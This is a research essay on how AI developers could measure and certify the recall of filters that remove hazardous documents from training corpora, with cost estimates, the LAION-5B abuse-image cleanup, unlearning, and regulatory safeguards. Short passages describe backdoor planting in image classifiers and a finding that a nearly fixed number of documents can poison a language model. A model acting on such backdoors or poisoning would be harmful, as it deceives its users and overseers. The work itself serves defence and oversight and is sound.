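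A good filter could easily fail the test with a sample of 6 million documents. If true recall were 99%, the null set would hold 40 hazardous documents, and the sample would contain none of them only 55% of the time. Allowing one hazardous document in the sample raises the required sample size to about 9.5 million, and the same filter would then pass about 75% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the total of 4,000 is known. The developer would have to estimate how many hazardous documents the filter had removed, which is hard if the filter also removes many harmless ones. If it removed 34 million documents, of which 3,900 were hazardous, the developer would have to read a sample of about 870,000 removed documents to find 100 hazardous ones, enough to estimate the number of hazardous documents removed to within about 20%.

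The quantile rule doesn't require the developer to know the total number of hazardous documents. For 95% recall, the filter must remove all 59 hazardous documents found in a random sample of the unfiltered corpus. If one document in 100,000 is hazardous, finding 59 means reviewing about 5.9 million documents, almost the same number as in the elusion sample.

Counting passages instead of documents doesn't reduce the amount of text to read. If the developer cut the corpus into 2.5 billion passages of 200 tokens, and each hazardous document contained one hazardous passage, it would need to sample 37.5 million passages, about as much text as 6 million documents.

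### What the labelling would cost

Shilov and colleagues attribute developers' reliance on keyword lists and small classifiers to the expense of good labels at the scale of a training corpus. Labelling a sample is much cheaper than labelling everything. Documents in the main *Deep Ignorance* corpus average about 1,220 tokens, so 6 million of them contain about 7.3 billion tokens. These are the costs at three assumed prices for a language model to read them:

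| Assumed price per million tokens | Cost of reading 6 million documents |
|---|---|
| $0.10 | $730 |
| $1 | $7,300 |
| $5 | $36,600 |

The model's instructions and answers would add to this, and instructions as long as the average document would roughly double it.

Comparing amounts of computation gives a similar picture and requires no assumption about prices. A language model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads. A 70-billion-parameter model, the size of the Llama model that labelled documents for *Deep Ignorance*, would need about 10²¹ operations to read the sample, or 3% of the computation in one of the project's training runs. Reading the whole main corpus would take more than twice the computation of that training run. Both shares would be smaller for a larger model trained on the same data.

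The false alarms are harder to deal with. The sample would contain about three hazardous documents on average if recall were exactly 95%, and fewer if it were higher. Experts would have to look for them among all the harmless documents that the model had flagged by mistake. The false-alarm rates and the five minutes per document here are again assumptions:

| Share of harmless documents flagged | Documents for experts to check | Expert hours |
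|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 60,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6,000 | 500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 600 | 50 |

If an expert costs $100 an hour, the first row comes to $500,000, far more than the cost of the model's reading. For comparison, *Deep Ignorance* cites a cost of over $200,000 for creating the WMDP datasets and questions.

The experts would also have to be extremely accurate. Among 60,000 false alarms, an expert who wrongly confirmed one in 10,000 would mislabel six documents as hazardous, and the filter would fail. The usual correction for labelling errors doesn't help when errors outnumber real cases by so much, so several experts would have to recheck each confirmed document.

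The documents that ModernBERT flagged in *Deep Ignorance* include an article about a basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, a news story about oil prices and a question about protecting software from reverse engineering. The researchers set a very low cut-off, and they say their filters probably have high false-alarm rates. A stronger model with precise instructions should do better, and the most common web pages may be easy to clear, which would keep the rate down. But nobody has published such a model's false-alarm rate on a random sample of a training corpus.

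A second model could reread the flagged documents before any expert saw them. If each model recognised 90% of hazardous documents and their mistakes were independent, both would flag 81% of them, and the sample would have to grow from 6 million to about 7.4 million to compensate. This assumes that the 90% rate holds for hazardous documents the filter missed, which are probably the hardest to recognise.

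### Sampling by classifier score

A developer whose classifier scores every document could read more of the high-scoring ones, where misses are most likely. Suppose the filter has missed 200 hazardous documents and 150 of them are among the million highest-scoring documents in the null set. A language model could read all million, and if it recognised all 150, deleting them would raise recall from 95% to nearly 99%.

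This improves the filter much more than it helps to certify it. The other 399 million documents could still contain too many hazardous ones, and ruling that out would take a random sample of 5,985,000 documents. Reading a million high-scoring documents would have reduced the required sample by only 15,000. If the developer read only 600,000 of the other documents and found none hazardous, up to 2,000 hazardous ones could remain, half of the assumed total.

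A much smaller sample requires an assumption about the low-scoring documents. If the developer assumed that the lowest-scoring 360 million contained nothing hazardous, it would have to sample only the other 40 million, and 600,000 documents would be enough. The sample would be ten times smaller because the developer would not check 90% of the null set. Without such an assumption, there is little room for improvement, since Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's lower bound is still 1.9 million documents on average.

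In the *Deep Ignorance* filter, the equivalent of the lowest-scoring group is the 375 million documents that never reached the ModernBERT classifier. Scoring the 34.5 million flagged documents took about 0.2% of the computation of a training run, so scoring the entire corpus would have taken under 3% if the documents were of similar length. The scores might have revealed hazardous documents that contained fewer than two of the keywords, but they would not have shown how many hazardous documents the classifier scored near zero.

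### LAION-5B and the lists of known images

LAION-5B shows what happens when a developer checks for known hazardous items instead of sampling. It is a list of 5.85 billion links to captioned pictures on the web, which developers used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Before publishing it, the nonprofit LAION applied what it called "rigorous filters" to remove illegal content (LAION, 2023). 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being Cleaned of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that LAION had been more cautious when asked on the chat service Discord about illegal material, saying "there's no guarantee all of them are out."

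In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that the dataset contained child sexual abuse material. Thiel, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, had found many hundreds of known images and many new ones that outside organisations later verified. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reported a total of 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations had validated 1,008.

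Thiel explained in an interview, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), that he began with the images most likely to be illegal rather than a random sample. He chose them by their keywords and by the "unsafe" scores from LAION's own classifier. He submitted their links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's fingerprint with those of known abuse images, and then looked for images similar to the ones it recognised. This was a sensible way to find illegal images, but it gives only a minimum count. About 30% of the links he checked were dead, and his "gut feeling" was that the true number was two to five times what he had found.

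LAION withdrew the dataset and released a new version in August 2024. LAION (2024) describes it as the first dataset of its kind "to be thoroughly cleaned of known links to suspected CSAM", meaning child sexual abuse material. LAION had compared its records with about 16.2 million hashes, which are short codes calculated from an image file or a web address, so nobody had to look at the images. The hashes came from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in the UK and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), and Thiel supplied another 3,114:

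| Source of the hashes | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|
| C3P | 1,129 |
| IWF | 18 |
| Thiel | 1,714 |
| Different links in total | 2,236 |

The two organisations' lists together matched at most 1,147 of the 2,236 links, or about half. Thiel's hashes matched the rest, and existed only because he had searched this dataset. If LAION had relied on the 16.2 million hashes alone, it could have declared the dataset free of everything on the lists while leaving at least 1,089 suspected links in it.

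LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links are probably dead. It limits the bound to material its partners knew about in July 2024, but it also cites the number to refute claims of many thousands of suspected links. A count of matches with known images can't disprove those claims, because it omits unreported images and altered copies of reported ones. The hashes match only identical files, so changing anything in an image breaks the match, as Thiel told Hendrix.

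LAION also removed about 65 million links whose images had an "unsafe" score above 0.95 and suspicious keywords in their text. It chose that cut-off because nearly all the matches scored above 0.99 and none, by its account, scored below 0.95. But according to LAION's log, Thiel had sent it hashes for 92 detected samples with scores below 0.95. LAION could remove those because it had their hashes, but an unreported image with a similar score would have stayed in.

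A random sample large enough to certify the cleaning would have been impractical. If the 2,236 links were 95% of the total, about 118 would remain among 5.85 billion. To rule out any more than that, someone would have to check about 149 million randomly chosen images and find none illegal. Thiel's access to PhotoDNA allowed five images a second, so the check would take almost a year. PhotoDNA also recognises only known images, so finding new ones would require people legally permitted to look at them.

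A developer that deleted all 24,453 WMDP papers from a text corpus would be in much the same position as LAION. The developer could truthfully report that no known paper remained, but would not know how many of the remaining lecture notes, forum posts and translations contained the same information.

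## If 95% of the documents are found, how much capability remains?

Recall counts every hazardous document equally, so 95% recall would mean that 95% of the danger is gone only if every document contributed equally to what a model can do. A few of the missed documents might be enough to preserve a capability, as might harmless text that nobody would label hazardous.

### How a skill declines as its examples disappear

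In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) withheld different fractions of a skill's training examples and measured what the models could still do. None of the skills was dangerous. The main one was responding to check in chess, and the others came from the board game Othello, chemical structures written as text, nested brackets and ordinary web pages. The largest models had 7 billion parameters.

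A language model learns by predicting each token, called a target, from the tokens before it. In most of the experiments, the models read all of the text, but training ignored their errors on all but a fraction f of the targets for the chosen skill. In chess, the targets for the skill were the moves played when the king was in check, about 7% of positions. The score compared the probability a model gave to legal escapes with the probability it gave to moves that left the king in check. Ignoring errors on the same number of random targets had no effect on the skill.

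If a filter misses 5% of the examples at random, f is 0.05. To predict the effect, Marosi and Antal treat each prediction as a mixture of what the skill's own targets teach, with weight f, and what the rest of the training data teaches. They assume that only the rest of the data teaches the unsafe moves. The odds of a legal escape, meaning its probability divided by the probability of an unsafe move, then rise in a straight line as f goes from 0 to 1:

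odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0)

Here odds(1) belongs to a model trained on all of the skill's targets and odds(0) to a model trained on none. The support s that the skill gets from the rest of the data is defined by

s / (1 + s) = odds(0) / odds(1)

Dividing the first equation by odds(1) gives

odds(f) / odds(1) = (f + s) / (1 + s)

The log odds, which are the natural logarithm of the odds, therefore shift by ln((f + s) / (1 + s)).

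In the chess models, s was about 0.15 early in training and about 0.015 in better-trained models. The formula gives these results:

| Recall of the filter | Odds left, s = 0.15 | Odds left, s = 0.015 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57% | 51% |
| 90% | 22% | 11% |
| 95% | 17% | 6.4% |
| 99% | 14% | 2.5% |
| 100% | 13% | 1.5% |

Raising recall from 95% to 100% lowers the log odds of a right answer by a further ln(0.20 / 0.15), or 0.3, when s is 0.15, and by ln(0.065 / 0.015), or about 1.5, when s is 0.015. Suppose an unfiltered model is right 90% of the time. With the higher support (s = 0.15), it would be right 61% of the time after filtering at 95% recall and 54% at 100%, so the last 5% of the documents hardly matters. With the lower support (s = 0.015), it would be right 37% of the time at 95% recall and 12% at 100%.

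The missed examples matter more in the better-trained model because they account for 77% of its remaining odds (0.05 / 0.065), compared with a quarter (0.05 / 0.20) in the less-trained model. Support fell during training because the odds for fully trained models grew fivefold, while the odds for models that never saw the targets grew only 1.5-fold. Support showed no trend with the number of parameters. A recall that was adequate for one model may therefore be too low for a better-trained one.

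These shifts apply to a single chess position. The overall score, which pools thousands of positions, moved only 0.55 to 0.67 times as much.

### Where the formula held

For chess, the formula worked without any fitting. Marosi and Antal calculated s from models trained on none of the targets and models trained on all of them, then predicted the scores of 15 small models in between. The typical error was 0.04 in log odds, and 0.09 for larger models with 64 million parameters. The formula also predicted how well 7-billion-parameter models recalled the capitals of countries, with an error of 0.14, though only at one fraction, 30%.

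The unfitted predictions were much worse for the other skills. They were off by 0.26 to 0.80 for five skills in Othello, chemistry and web text, and by 1.7 for matching brackets, which is more than the whole difference between 95% and 100% recall in the better-trained chess model. Fitting two parameters for each skill reduced the errors to between 0.10 and 0.42, but a developer could do that only for a skill it had already tested at several fractions.

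Nobody in this study measured the support for hazardous knowledge, so the calculation is only an illustration for that kind of knowledge. The calculation also assumes that the missed examples are random, but a real filter tends to miss documents that resemble one another, like the letters about the "air truck" in the STAIRS study. If a filter removes everything on 19 of 20 equally sized dangerous topics and nothing on the last, recall is 95%, but the model learns the last topic as well as it would with no filter.

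### What harmless text teaches

A model keeps some of the skill even at 100% recall, as the last row of the table shows. Marosi and Antal tested this by training chess models only on games without checks. At the first check of a new game, these models ranked the move that was played above every other legal reply in 65% to 68% of games. Models trained on ordinary games did so in 68% to 71%.

However, the models without checks had not learned that they had to respond to a check. They gave legal moves only about half of their probability, compared with 85% to 91% for the ordinary models. They could distinguish good replies from bad ones, but often gave a higher probability to an illegal move that ignored the check.

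Much of this knowledge came from related positions. When Marosi and Antal also withheld the targets from positions where a careless move would expose the king, s fell by 63%. Withholding random groups of positions reduced s by 33% or 19%, roughly in line with the number of positions withheld. A forget set for biological weapons might work the same way, with ordinary virology papers supplying much of the support. Counting those papers as hazardous would lower the support but also remove a much larger amount of useful text.

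Missing a small share of the documents also makes the skill easier to restore. Someone with access to a model's weights can fine-tune it, or train it further, on the missing material. To acquire the skill, small chess models that had trained on 3% of the check targets needed a quarter as much further training as models that had trained on none. The difference between 97% and 100% recall can therefore matter to an attacker even if the models trained at both levels fail the same test.

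### From examples to whole documents

A filter removes documents, and developers usually replace what they remove. In chess, this made a large difference, because games containing a check supplied about 94% of the training text. When Marosi and Antal discarded such games and drew replacements from the same source, some of the replacements also contained checks and slipped through. With r for the filter's recall, the density of check positions that remained was

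f = (1 − r) / (1 − 0.942r)

At 95% recall, f is 0.48, so nearly half of the original density remains. Reducing f to 10% requires about 99.4% recall. The effect nearly disappears when the unwanted documents are rare. If they make up 1% of the text, the 0.942 becomes 0.01, and 95% recall leaves 5.05% of the original density. The missed share is therefore a good approximation to f for hazardous documents.

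In a test on code, Marosi and Antal trained a 7-billion-parameter model on text from which they had removed all but 3% of the Rust programming language content. It predicted 52% of Rust terms correctly, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model with the same general ability. On 212 small programming tasks, about 18% of the filtered model's attempts compiled, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. After both models had trained on another 500 million tokens of unfiltered text, the figures were 37% and 41%.

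A filter with 97% recall more than halved the success rate, but the model could still write some working Rust. No 7-billion-parameter model was trained without any Rust, so we can't tell how much of the remaining ability came from the 3% the filter missed and how much from other programming languages.

The same recall also affected subjects differently. In smaller models, leaving 3% of the text on astronomy, Rust and Chinese in the training data delayed learning in all three. The delay, measured as the extra general progress a model needed to reach a given score, was more than three times as long for Rust as for Chinese, with astronomy in between. A single table of recall against lost capability would therefore not work for every subject.

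### Comparing filters with methods that tolerate misses

Shilov and colleagues measured how filtering gets worse as more of the unwanted text goes unrecognised. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the knowledge to remove. The Spanish stories contained about 720 million tokens, so a filter with 95% recall would have left about 36 million in the training data. Leaving even a small percentage of the Spanish stories unrecognised made the model much better at Spanish.

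They compared filtering with gradient masking, which keeps the unwanted documents in the training data but limits which parameters they can change. The developer reserves a small part of the model's parameters for the unwanted subject. Recognised documents update only that part, and the developer sets it to zero after training. Unrecognised documents can update the whole model, but most of their influence still goes to the reserved part, apparently because it already handles similar text.

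When 20% of the Spanish was unlabelled, the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the reserved parameters were removed, it knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. This percentage, the leakage, stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models. For filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from every document the filter misses.

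With 1% of the forget set unrecognised, the masked model's English was only about as good as that of a filtered model 80% of the way through training. The largest model Shilov and colleagues tested had 254 million parameters, too small for meaningful tests of dangerous capabilities.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested a related method, GRAM, on subjects closer to the real concern: virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, along with the programming language Lisp. Their models had 800 million parameters. In one experiment, they labelled only half of the training data, so the filter could remove only half of the text on each subject. The filtered model did as well on the withheld subjects as an unfiltered model that had completed 85% of its training. The GRAM model did as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 60%.

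At 50% recall, filtering removed very little capability. Roland and colleagues do not report a result at 95%, and extrapolating linearly from their 50% result would be a guess. In the chess formula, most of the remaining odds at low recall come from the missed examples, and support from other text becomes the larger source only when f falls below s.

### Trading harmless text for higher recall

A developer can raise recall by lowering the classifier's cut-off score and deleting more harmless text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tested whether this could make up for a poor classifier. The researchers removed medical text from the training data of models with up to 521 million parameters, using different cut-offs. Lower cut-offs removed more medical knowledge but also made the models worse at other subjects. Larger models recovered much of their ability in those subjects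 from the remaining text, so the researchers conclude that even a bad classifier can filter effectively if the developer can train a large enough model.

They also flipped some of the classifier's labels at random. The first few errors did the most damage to filtering. Since their best classifier already disagreed with its reference labels on 11% of tokens, improving a good classifier may be worth more than the change in its error rate suggests. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of low recall, though, because flipping labels at random also causes harmless text to be deleted.

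A classifier's accuracy was a poor guide to how much capability its filter removed. The paper compares a filter for whole documents with one for individual tokens, in models with 1.8 billion parameters:

| Filter | Classifier's F1 score | Training an unfiltered model would need to match it on medical text |
|---|---|---|
| Whole documents | 0.94 | about 1/30 |
| Individual tokens | 0.89 | less than 1/7,000 |

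The document filter scored better but had a much weaker effect. The scores aren't directly comparable, because one is calculated over documents and the other over tokens. Recall figures calculated in these two ways aren't directly comparable either.

Another way to catch more of the unwanted text is to delete neighbouring subjects too. Shilov and colleagues tried this on Wikipedia, deleting articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment as well as biology. This removed only slightly more knowledge of biology than deleting the biology articles alone. With the biology-only filter, the model still knew as much biology as an unfiltered model learns from about 5% of its training, compared with about 4% for the broader filter. The broader filter did far more damage to the model's knowledge of the neighbouring subjects.

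### Does the fraction matter, or the number?

The research on incomplete forget sets began with images. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, the researchers added a small white patch to 500 of the 50,000 images used to train a classifier and labelled all 500 as the same class. The classifier learned to put any image with the patch in that class, which is called a backdoor. Retraining removed the backdoor when the researchers left out all 500 manipulated images, but not when they left out only 80% of them. The remaining 100 images, or 0.2% of the training data, were enough to keep the backdoor working.

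In another experiment, the researchers swapped the labels on half of the cat and dog pictures. This time, retraining helped steadily more as they identified more of the wrong labels. The effect of missing a given share of the examples therefore depends on what those examples teach. A backdoor is one simple association, which a model can learn from a few consistent examples, whereas telling cats from dogs depends on many examples that partly contradict one another.

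Hazardous knowledge probably includes both single facts and procedural skills. A model might learn a single fact, such as the name of a reagent, from only a few documents, while its skill at carrying out a long procedure might decline more gradually as documents are removed.

If a few examples are enough to teach a model something dangerous, a fixed recall target is the wrong standard, because at any given recall the number of missed documents grows with the training data. Shilov and colleagues cite Souly and colleagues (2025), who found that poisoning a language model takes a nearly constant number of documents, however large the model and its training data. Suppose 200 missed documents were enough to teach a dangerous fact. Recall would then have to exceed 95% if the corpus contained 4,000 hazardous documents, and 99.5% if it contained 40,000.

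Shilov and colleagues extend this finding from malicious documents to mislabelled ones and conclude that larger models need more accurate classifiers. This worry is reasonable, though a model may learn less efficiently from ordinary scientific papers than from documents an attacker wrote to teach it.

So far, the evidence on ordinary knowledge suggests the opposite. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, larger models trained on more text, so the same classifier let more medical tokens through. Filtering still became more effective as models grew, measured by how much less training an unfiltered model would need to reach the same result. Marosi and Antal attribute this to the fall in s, which means that a filtered model drops further behind an unfiltered one as both improve.

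However, a filtered model can fall further behind an unfiltered one and still improve enough to become dangerous. The paper on the medical experiments also warns that the trend could reverse if very capable models learn from a handful of examples. The experiments could not settle this question because their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters.

### Can unlearning work from part of a forget set?

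Some unlearning methods need only a small part of the forget set. In the backdoor experiment, SSD succeeded when researchers had identified just 50 of the 500 manipulated images. SSD finds the parameters that matter much more for the identified images than for the rest of the training data and shrinks them. It worked because the backdoor depended on a few parameters. It did nothing for the swapped cats and dogs, where the damage was spread more evenly, and it reduced accuracy on normal images by about nine percentage points.

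*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* describes RELOAD, a method that resets the parameters most closely tied to the forget set and then retrains on the remaining data. RELOAD corrected poisoned image classifiers when only 10% of the bad images were known. The researchers also tested it on language models, but the task was to forget fictitious authors. It worked when they removed 1% of the authors. At 5% and 10%, the model forgot them but lost some of its general ability. These tests didn't measure whether RELOAD could remove hazardous knowledge when only some of the hazardous documents are known.

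In *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the unlearning of hazardous knowledge, using the WMDP questions and a 7-billion-parameter model. They masked random tokens in every forget document before unlearning. The results hardly changed until they masked more than about 30% of the tokens. Rewriting the documents with a language model also made little difference. They suggest that the unlearning methods respond to the documents' main ideas, which remain after both masking and rewriting.

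Hiding 30% of a document's tokens is different from missing the document entirely, because a reader can still tell what it is about. Every document in this experiment's forget set still contributed some information. If a developer never finds the documents on one technique, the forget set won't contain even a partial document for unlearning that technique.

Even so, suppressing a subject may not require a complete list of the documents about it. The WMDP papers are only a sample of writing on dangerous subjects, and Wang and colleagues mention earlier research in which a small subset of the forget documents was enough.

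Knowledge removed with this approach often comes back. Shilov and colleagues applied RMU, one of the two unlearning methods in the tests with hidden tokens, to a model trained on Wikipedia. The model recovered its biology knowledge after fine-tuning on 13 million tokens of biology text, while a model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million. Marosi and Antal found a similar gap in chess. Models that had never trained on the skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to learn it as models that had unlearned it. Some of the unlearned models recovered most of the skill within 12 training steps that included no check targets.

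Unlearning from a partial forget set therefore seems most useful when the developer controls access to the model and nobody else can fine-tune it. For a model with public weights, filtering is more durable, but its effectiveness depends directly on recall.

How the developer found the partial list also matters. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* assumes that the identified examples are a random selection of the bad ones, as they would be if someone carefully checked a random part of the training data. The documents a classifier finds aren't a random selection. If the 5% it missed were all on one subject, unlearning from a random 10% of the hazardous documents might even work better than unlearning from the 95% it found. The sample a developer draws to measure recall is random in this way, but the developer couldn't use it both for unlearning and for testing the result.

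### What a model's score can reveal about recall

If the chess formula applied to a hazardous skill, a developer could also use it to calculate the largest share of training examples the filter could have missed. The share of the odds that remains after filtering, (f + s) / (1 + s), is never smaller than f. If a filtered model had 6.4% of the unfiltered model's odds, the filter could have missed at most 6.4% of the training examples, whatever the value of s.

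This limit may be too loose to be useful. If an unfiltered model scores 50% on a four-option multiple-choice test and the filtered model has to guess, the filtered model would score 25%. Its odds of answering correctly would be 1/3, compared with 1 for the unfiltered model, so the missed share could be as high as a third. *Deep Ignorance* inferred from near-random scores that its filter's recall was high enough. On a test like this one, missing 5% of the examples would raise the expected score from 25% to only 26.8%. With 1,000 questions, ordinary sampling error is about 1.4 points, so the developer could easily overlook the difference.

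Putting some of the removed documents back also wouldn't let the developer separate the effect of the missed documents from the support of harmless text. Under the formula, the odds rise in a straight line as the documents return, and many combinations of f and s give exactly the same line. To measure s on its own, the developer would need a model trained on none of the skill's examples, and producing that model requires the complete forget set that the developer is trying to certify.

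### Weighting documents by their importance

One response is to give each hazardous document a weight that reflects how much it adds to a dangerous capability, and to calculate

weighted recall = (total weight of the documents found) / (total weight of all hazardous documents)

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 hazardous documents. Ten describe a complete procedure and get a weight of 100 each, while the other 990 mention parts of it and get a weight of 1 each. The total weight is 1,990. A filter that misses exactly ten documents has a recall of 99%, but its weighted recall is 99.5% if it misses ten of the minor documents and 49.7% if it misses the ten complete procedures.

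The 59-document test for 95% recall would pass these two filters equally often. A random 59 of the 1,000 documents would include none of the ten most important ones about 54% of the time, so either filter would pass at that rate. The certificate would be correct, since recall is above 95%, but it wouldn't show that half of the weight remained.

The developer could sample more of the important documents by making each document's chance of selection proportional to its weight. But the developer would have to know the weights before drawing the sample, including those of hazardous documents that the filter had missed.

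Experts could assign weights by judgement, as lawyers do when they call a document "hot". They would probably agree that a full procedure matters more than a passing mention, but would find it harder to decide whether it matters ten times as much or a thousand times as much. The weighted recall in the example depends almost entirely on that choice.

A document's importance also depends on which others remain. Suppose two documents contain the same essential step. Removing only one changes nothing, because the model can learn the step from the other, but removing both might eliminate the capability. If a researcher tested the documents one at a time, each would appear unimportant.

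A document's subject is also an unreliable guide to its influence. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* acknowledges that its classifier looks for medical knowledge, although the aim is to find whatever text improves medical ability. Some of that text may not look medical. In an extreme case, the chess models learned to rank replies to check from games without any checks, all of which would have counted as harmless.

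The paper suggests choosing what to filter with data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. Data attribution could supply weights, but it generally requires a trained model that already shows the behaviour. The weights might also change during training, as the contribution of the missed examples did in chess.

Weights may be easier to measure for groups of documents than for single ones. A developer could train small models with and without each group and use the results to predict what would happen in a large one. Marosi and Antal made accurate predictions of this kind for six skills in 7-billion-parameter models, using models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters. Those skills, such as choosing between "is" and "are", already appear in small models, but many dangerous capabilities don't, so there would be no effect to measure in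 the small models.

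## What would a regulator need before relying on a recall figure?

A regulator would need a substitute for the checks on a recall figure that an opponent provides in a lawsuit, because a developer certifying its own corpus may have no opponent. The opponent in a lawsuit usually took part in the events, so it knows some of what the files should contain. The Future Society and IEEE's *Model Protocol for Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* (2023), a template agreement for litigants, lets the requesting party supply up to 500 documents that it believes are in the collection, or similar ones, as examples for training the search. These might come from a witness or a whistleblower. The searching party may ignore them, but it must disclose whether it used them and can expect a challenge if its production lacks documents of that kind.

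In a lawsuit, the opposing party can also raise an objection with the judge and get a further search if it shows that something is missing. Few people outside an AI company know what its training data contains, so few could notice a gap in the forget set. If the company discovers missed content after releasing a model's weights, it can't take back the copies that people have downloaded.

A regulator could take the opponent's place only if it had the right to see the evidence. The plaintiffs in *Schulte v. LinkedIn* had no such right, because their agreement required the company to disclose only that it used TAR. According to Minerva26, the 2023 agreement didn't provide for language-model review, and the parties never tried to amend it. A regulator that asked developers only whether they filter their training data would learn little more than those plaintiffs were entitled to know.

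### Privilege review and Rule 502(d)

Before handing documents over, lawyers look for privileged ones they may withhold, such as confidential advice to the client and material prepared for the lawsuit. This privilege review is a closer parallel to filtering than the search for responsive documents is, because the opponent gets to read any privileged document the lawyers miss, while a missed responsive document stays hidden. With 1,000 privileged documents and 95% recall, the opponent receives 50, and a single memo about the weaknesses of the case could do most of the harm.

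Disclosure can also forfeit the privilege, a loss that lawyers call waiver. According to the explanatory note in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2023), a few courts used to find a waiver after any accidental disclosure, no matter how careful the party had been. One appeals court extended the waiver to undisclosed documents on the same subject. Lawyers therefore checked everything, and litigants complained that the cost had become prohibitive.

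Congress responded in 2008 with Rule 502. Under its default provision, 502(b), a party keeps the privilege if the disclosure was accidental and the party took reasonable steps to prevent it and promptly took reasonable steps to correct it. The two sides can still argue at length about what was reasonable. Rule 502(d) avoids that argument by letting a federal court order that disclosing a document in the lawsuit does not waive the privilege in that case or any other federal or state case. The order can apply regardless of how careful the party was.

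The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on the Effective Use of Federal Rule of Evidence 502(d) Orders* (2022) explains how a party gets a document back, or "claws it back". The party notifies the other side, which must promptly return, set aside or destroy the document. Usually the two sides can then dispute only whether the document is privileged. In *Rajala v. McGuire Woods*, the defendant argued that the plaintiff had been careless, but the court held that this made no difference under the order.

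Rule 502(d) reduces the harm from missing a privileged document in review, so a party can rely on software or sampling instead of reading every document. It doesn't improve the review's recall, and it can't fully undo a disclosure. The Sedona Conference warns that the contents of a privileged document "cannot be removed from the minds of adversaries", and considers it risky to hand over documents without any privilege review.

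Delay makes a clawback harder to justify. In July 2026, a federal court in Washington, D.C., refused to include a Rule 502(d) provision that the plaintiffs opposed. Favro explains in *Addressing the Shifting Landscape for Rule 502(d) Non-Waiver Orders* that the court worried a party might demand a document back long after others had relied on it in a motion or deposition. Favro criticises the ruling because the rule doesn't require both sides to consent, and suggests setting deadlines for clawbacks instead of refusing the provision.

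A 502(d) order works because the recipients are known and a court can stop them from using the document. A developer has similar control over a model that runs only on its own servers. If the developer finds a missed document, it can suspend access, block certain answers, or retrain the model without the document. Unlearning comes closest to removing the document's contents from the model, but fine-tuning often brings the knowledge back. None of these measures affects copies of the weights that other people have already downloaded.

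A regulator could demand higher recall from a developer that plans to release its model's weights than from one that keeps control of its model, because the developer can't correct its mistakes once the weights are released. The best substitute for later correction is to delay the release while vetted users and outside testers look for problems.

### Safeguards and what they would catch

Litigants and developers both benefit from a high recall estimate, so a regulator's safeguards should limit how much the developer can influence the result:

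| Safeguard | Problem it would catch |
|---|---|
| The developer files the sampling plan before the test | Changes to the definition, sample size or pass mark after seeing results |
| Outsiders draw and label the sample | A convenient choice of documents, or lenient labels |
| Labellers don't know which documents the filter removed | Labels influenced by what the filter decided |
| Outsiders plant hazardous documents | A filter or labeller that overlooks known kinds of hazardous document |
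| The developer lists sources that it never searched | Hazardous documents outside the measured collection |
| The developer takes one final test and reports all earlier ones | A pass obtained by trying repeatedly |

A regulator could enforce the first two by requiring the developer to file a hash of every document and the filter's decision on it. The regulator would then choose a random number that determines the sample. The developer couldn't replace a document after learning it was in the sample, because the hash would no longer match.

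The plan should also set a pass mark for the whole process. Under the Future Society and IEEE protocol, a keyword search ordinarily passes its numerical test if it excludes no more than one responsive document for every ten it keeps. The later review passes if its estimated recall is at least 75%. A party that barely passed both would have an overall recall of (10/11) × 75%, or about 68%.

Blinding would work less well on a training corpus than in a lawsuit, because almost everything the filter keeps is plainly harmless. Blinding would help most with the documents that a language model flags for experts, if the experts also receive some documents that the filter removed.

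Sources that were never searched can contain more hazardous documents than the filter misses. Suppose a filter removes 3,800 of 4,000 hazardous web pages, a recall of 95%, but the developer also trains on an unfiltered archive with another 1,000 hazardous documents. Recall over all the training data is 3,800 / 5,000, or 76%. A regulator would therefore need a list of all training sources, including any data added after filtering, such as the text used for fine-tuning.

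The record of earlier tests matters because a developer could otherwise test many inadequate filters and submit the one that passed by luck.

Someone should also read the missed documents that the sample turns up. Under the protocol, the search may need more work if even one of them is both important and unique, meaning its information isn't in the documents the search found. A regulator could borrow the importance test, but the uniqueness test would give the wrong answer, because a litigant can ignore a missed document if it has already handed over another with the same information, while a developer has to remove every copy.

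### The limits of planted documents

Planted documents are attractive because they take much less work than random sampling. If outsiders add 59 hazardous documents to the corpus and the filter removes all of them, a regulator can be 95% confident that the filter's recall on documents of that kind is at least 95%. In the earlier example, the same assurance for all hazardous documents required a random sample of about 6 million documents.

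Planted documents test recall only for documents that resemble them. Suppose 80% of a corpus's hazardous documents resemble the planted ones, and the filter finds 99.9% of those. The other 20% use unfamiliar wording, and the filter finds only a quarter of them. Overall recall is 85%, but the filter has a 94% chance of finding all 59 planted documents. Planting more documents would help only if somebody thought of the unfamiliar wording. The searchers in the STAIRS study could not have planted a letter about an "air truck" before they learned the name.

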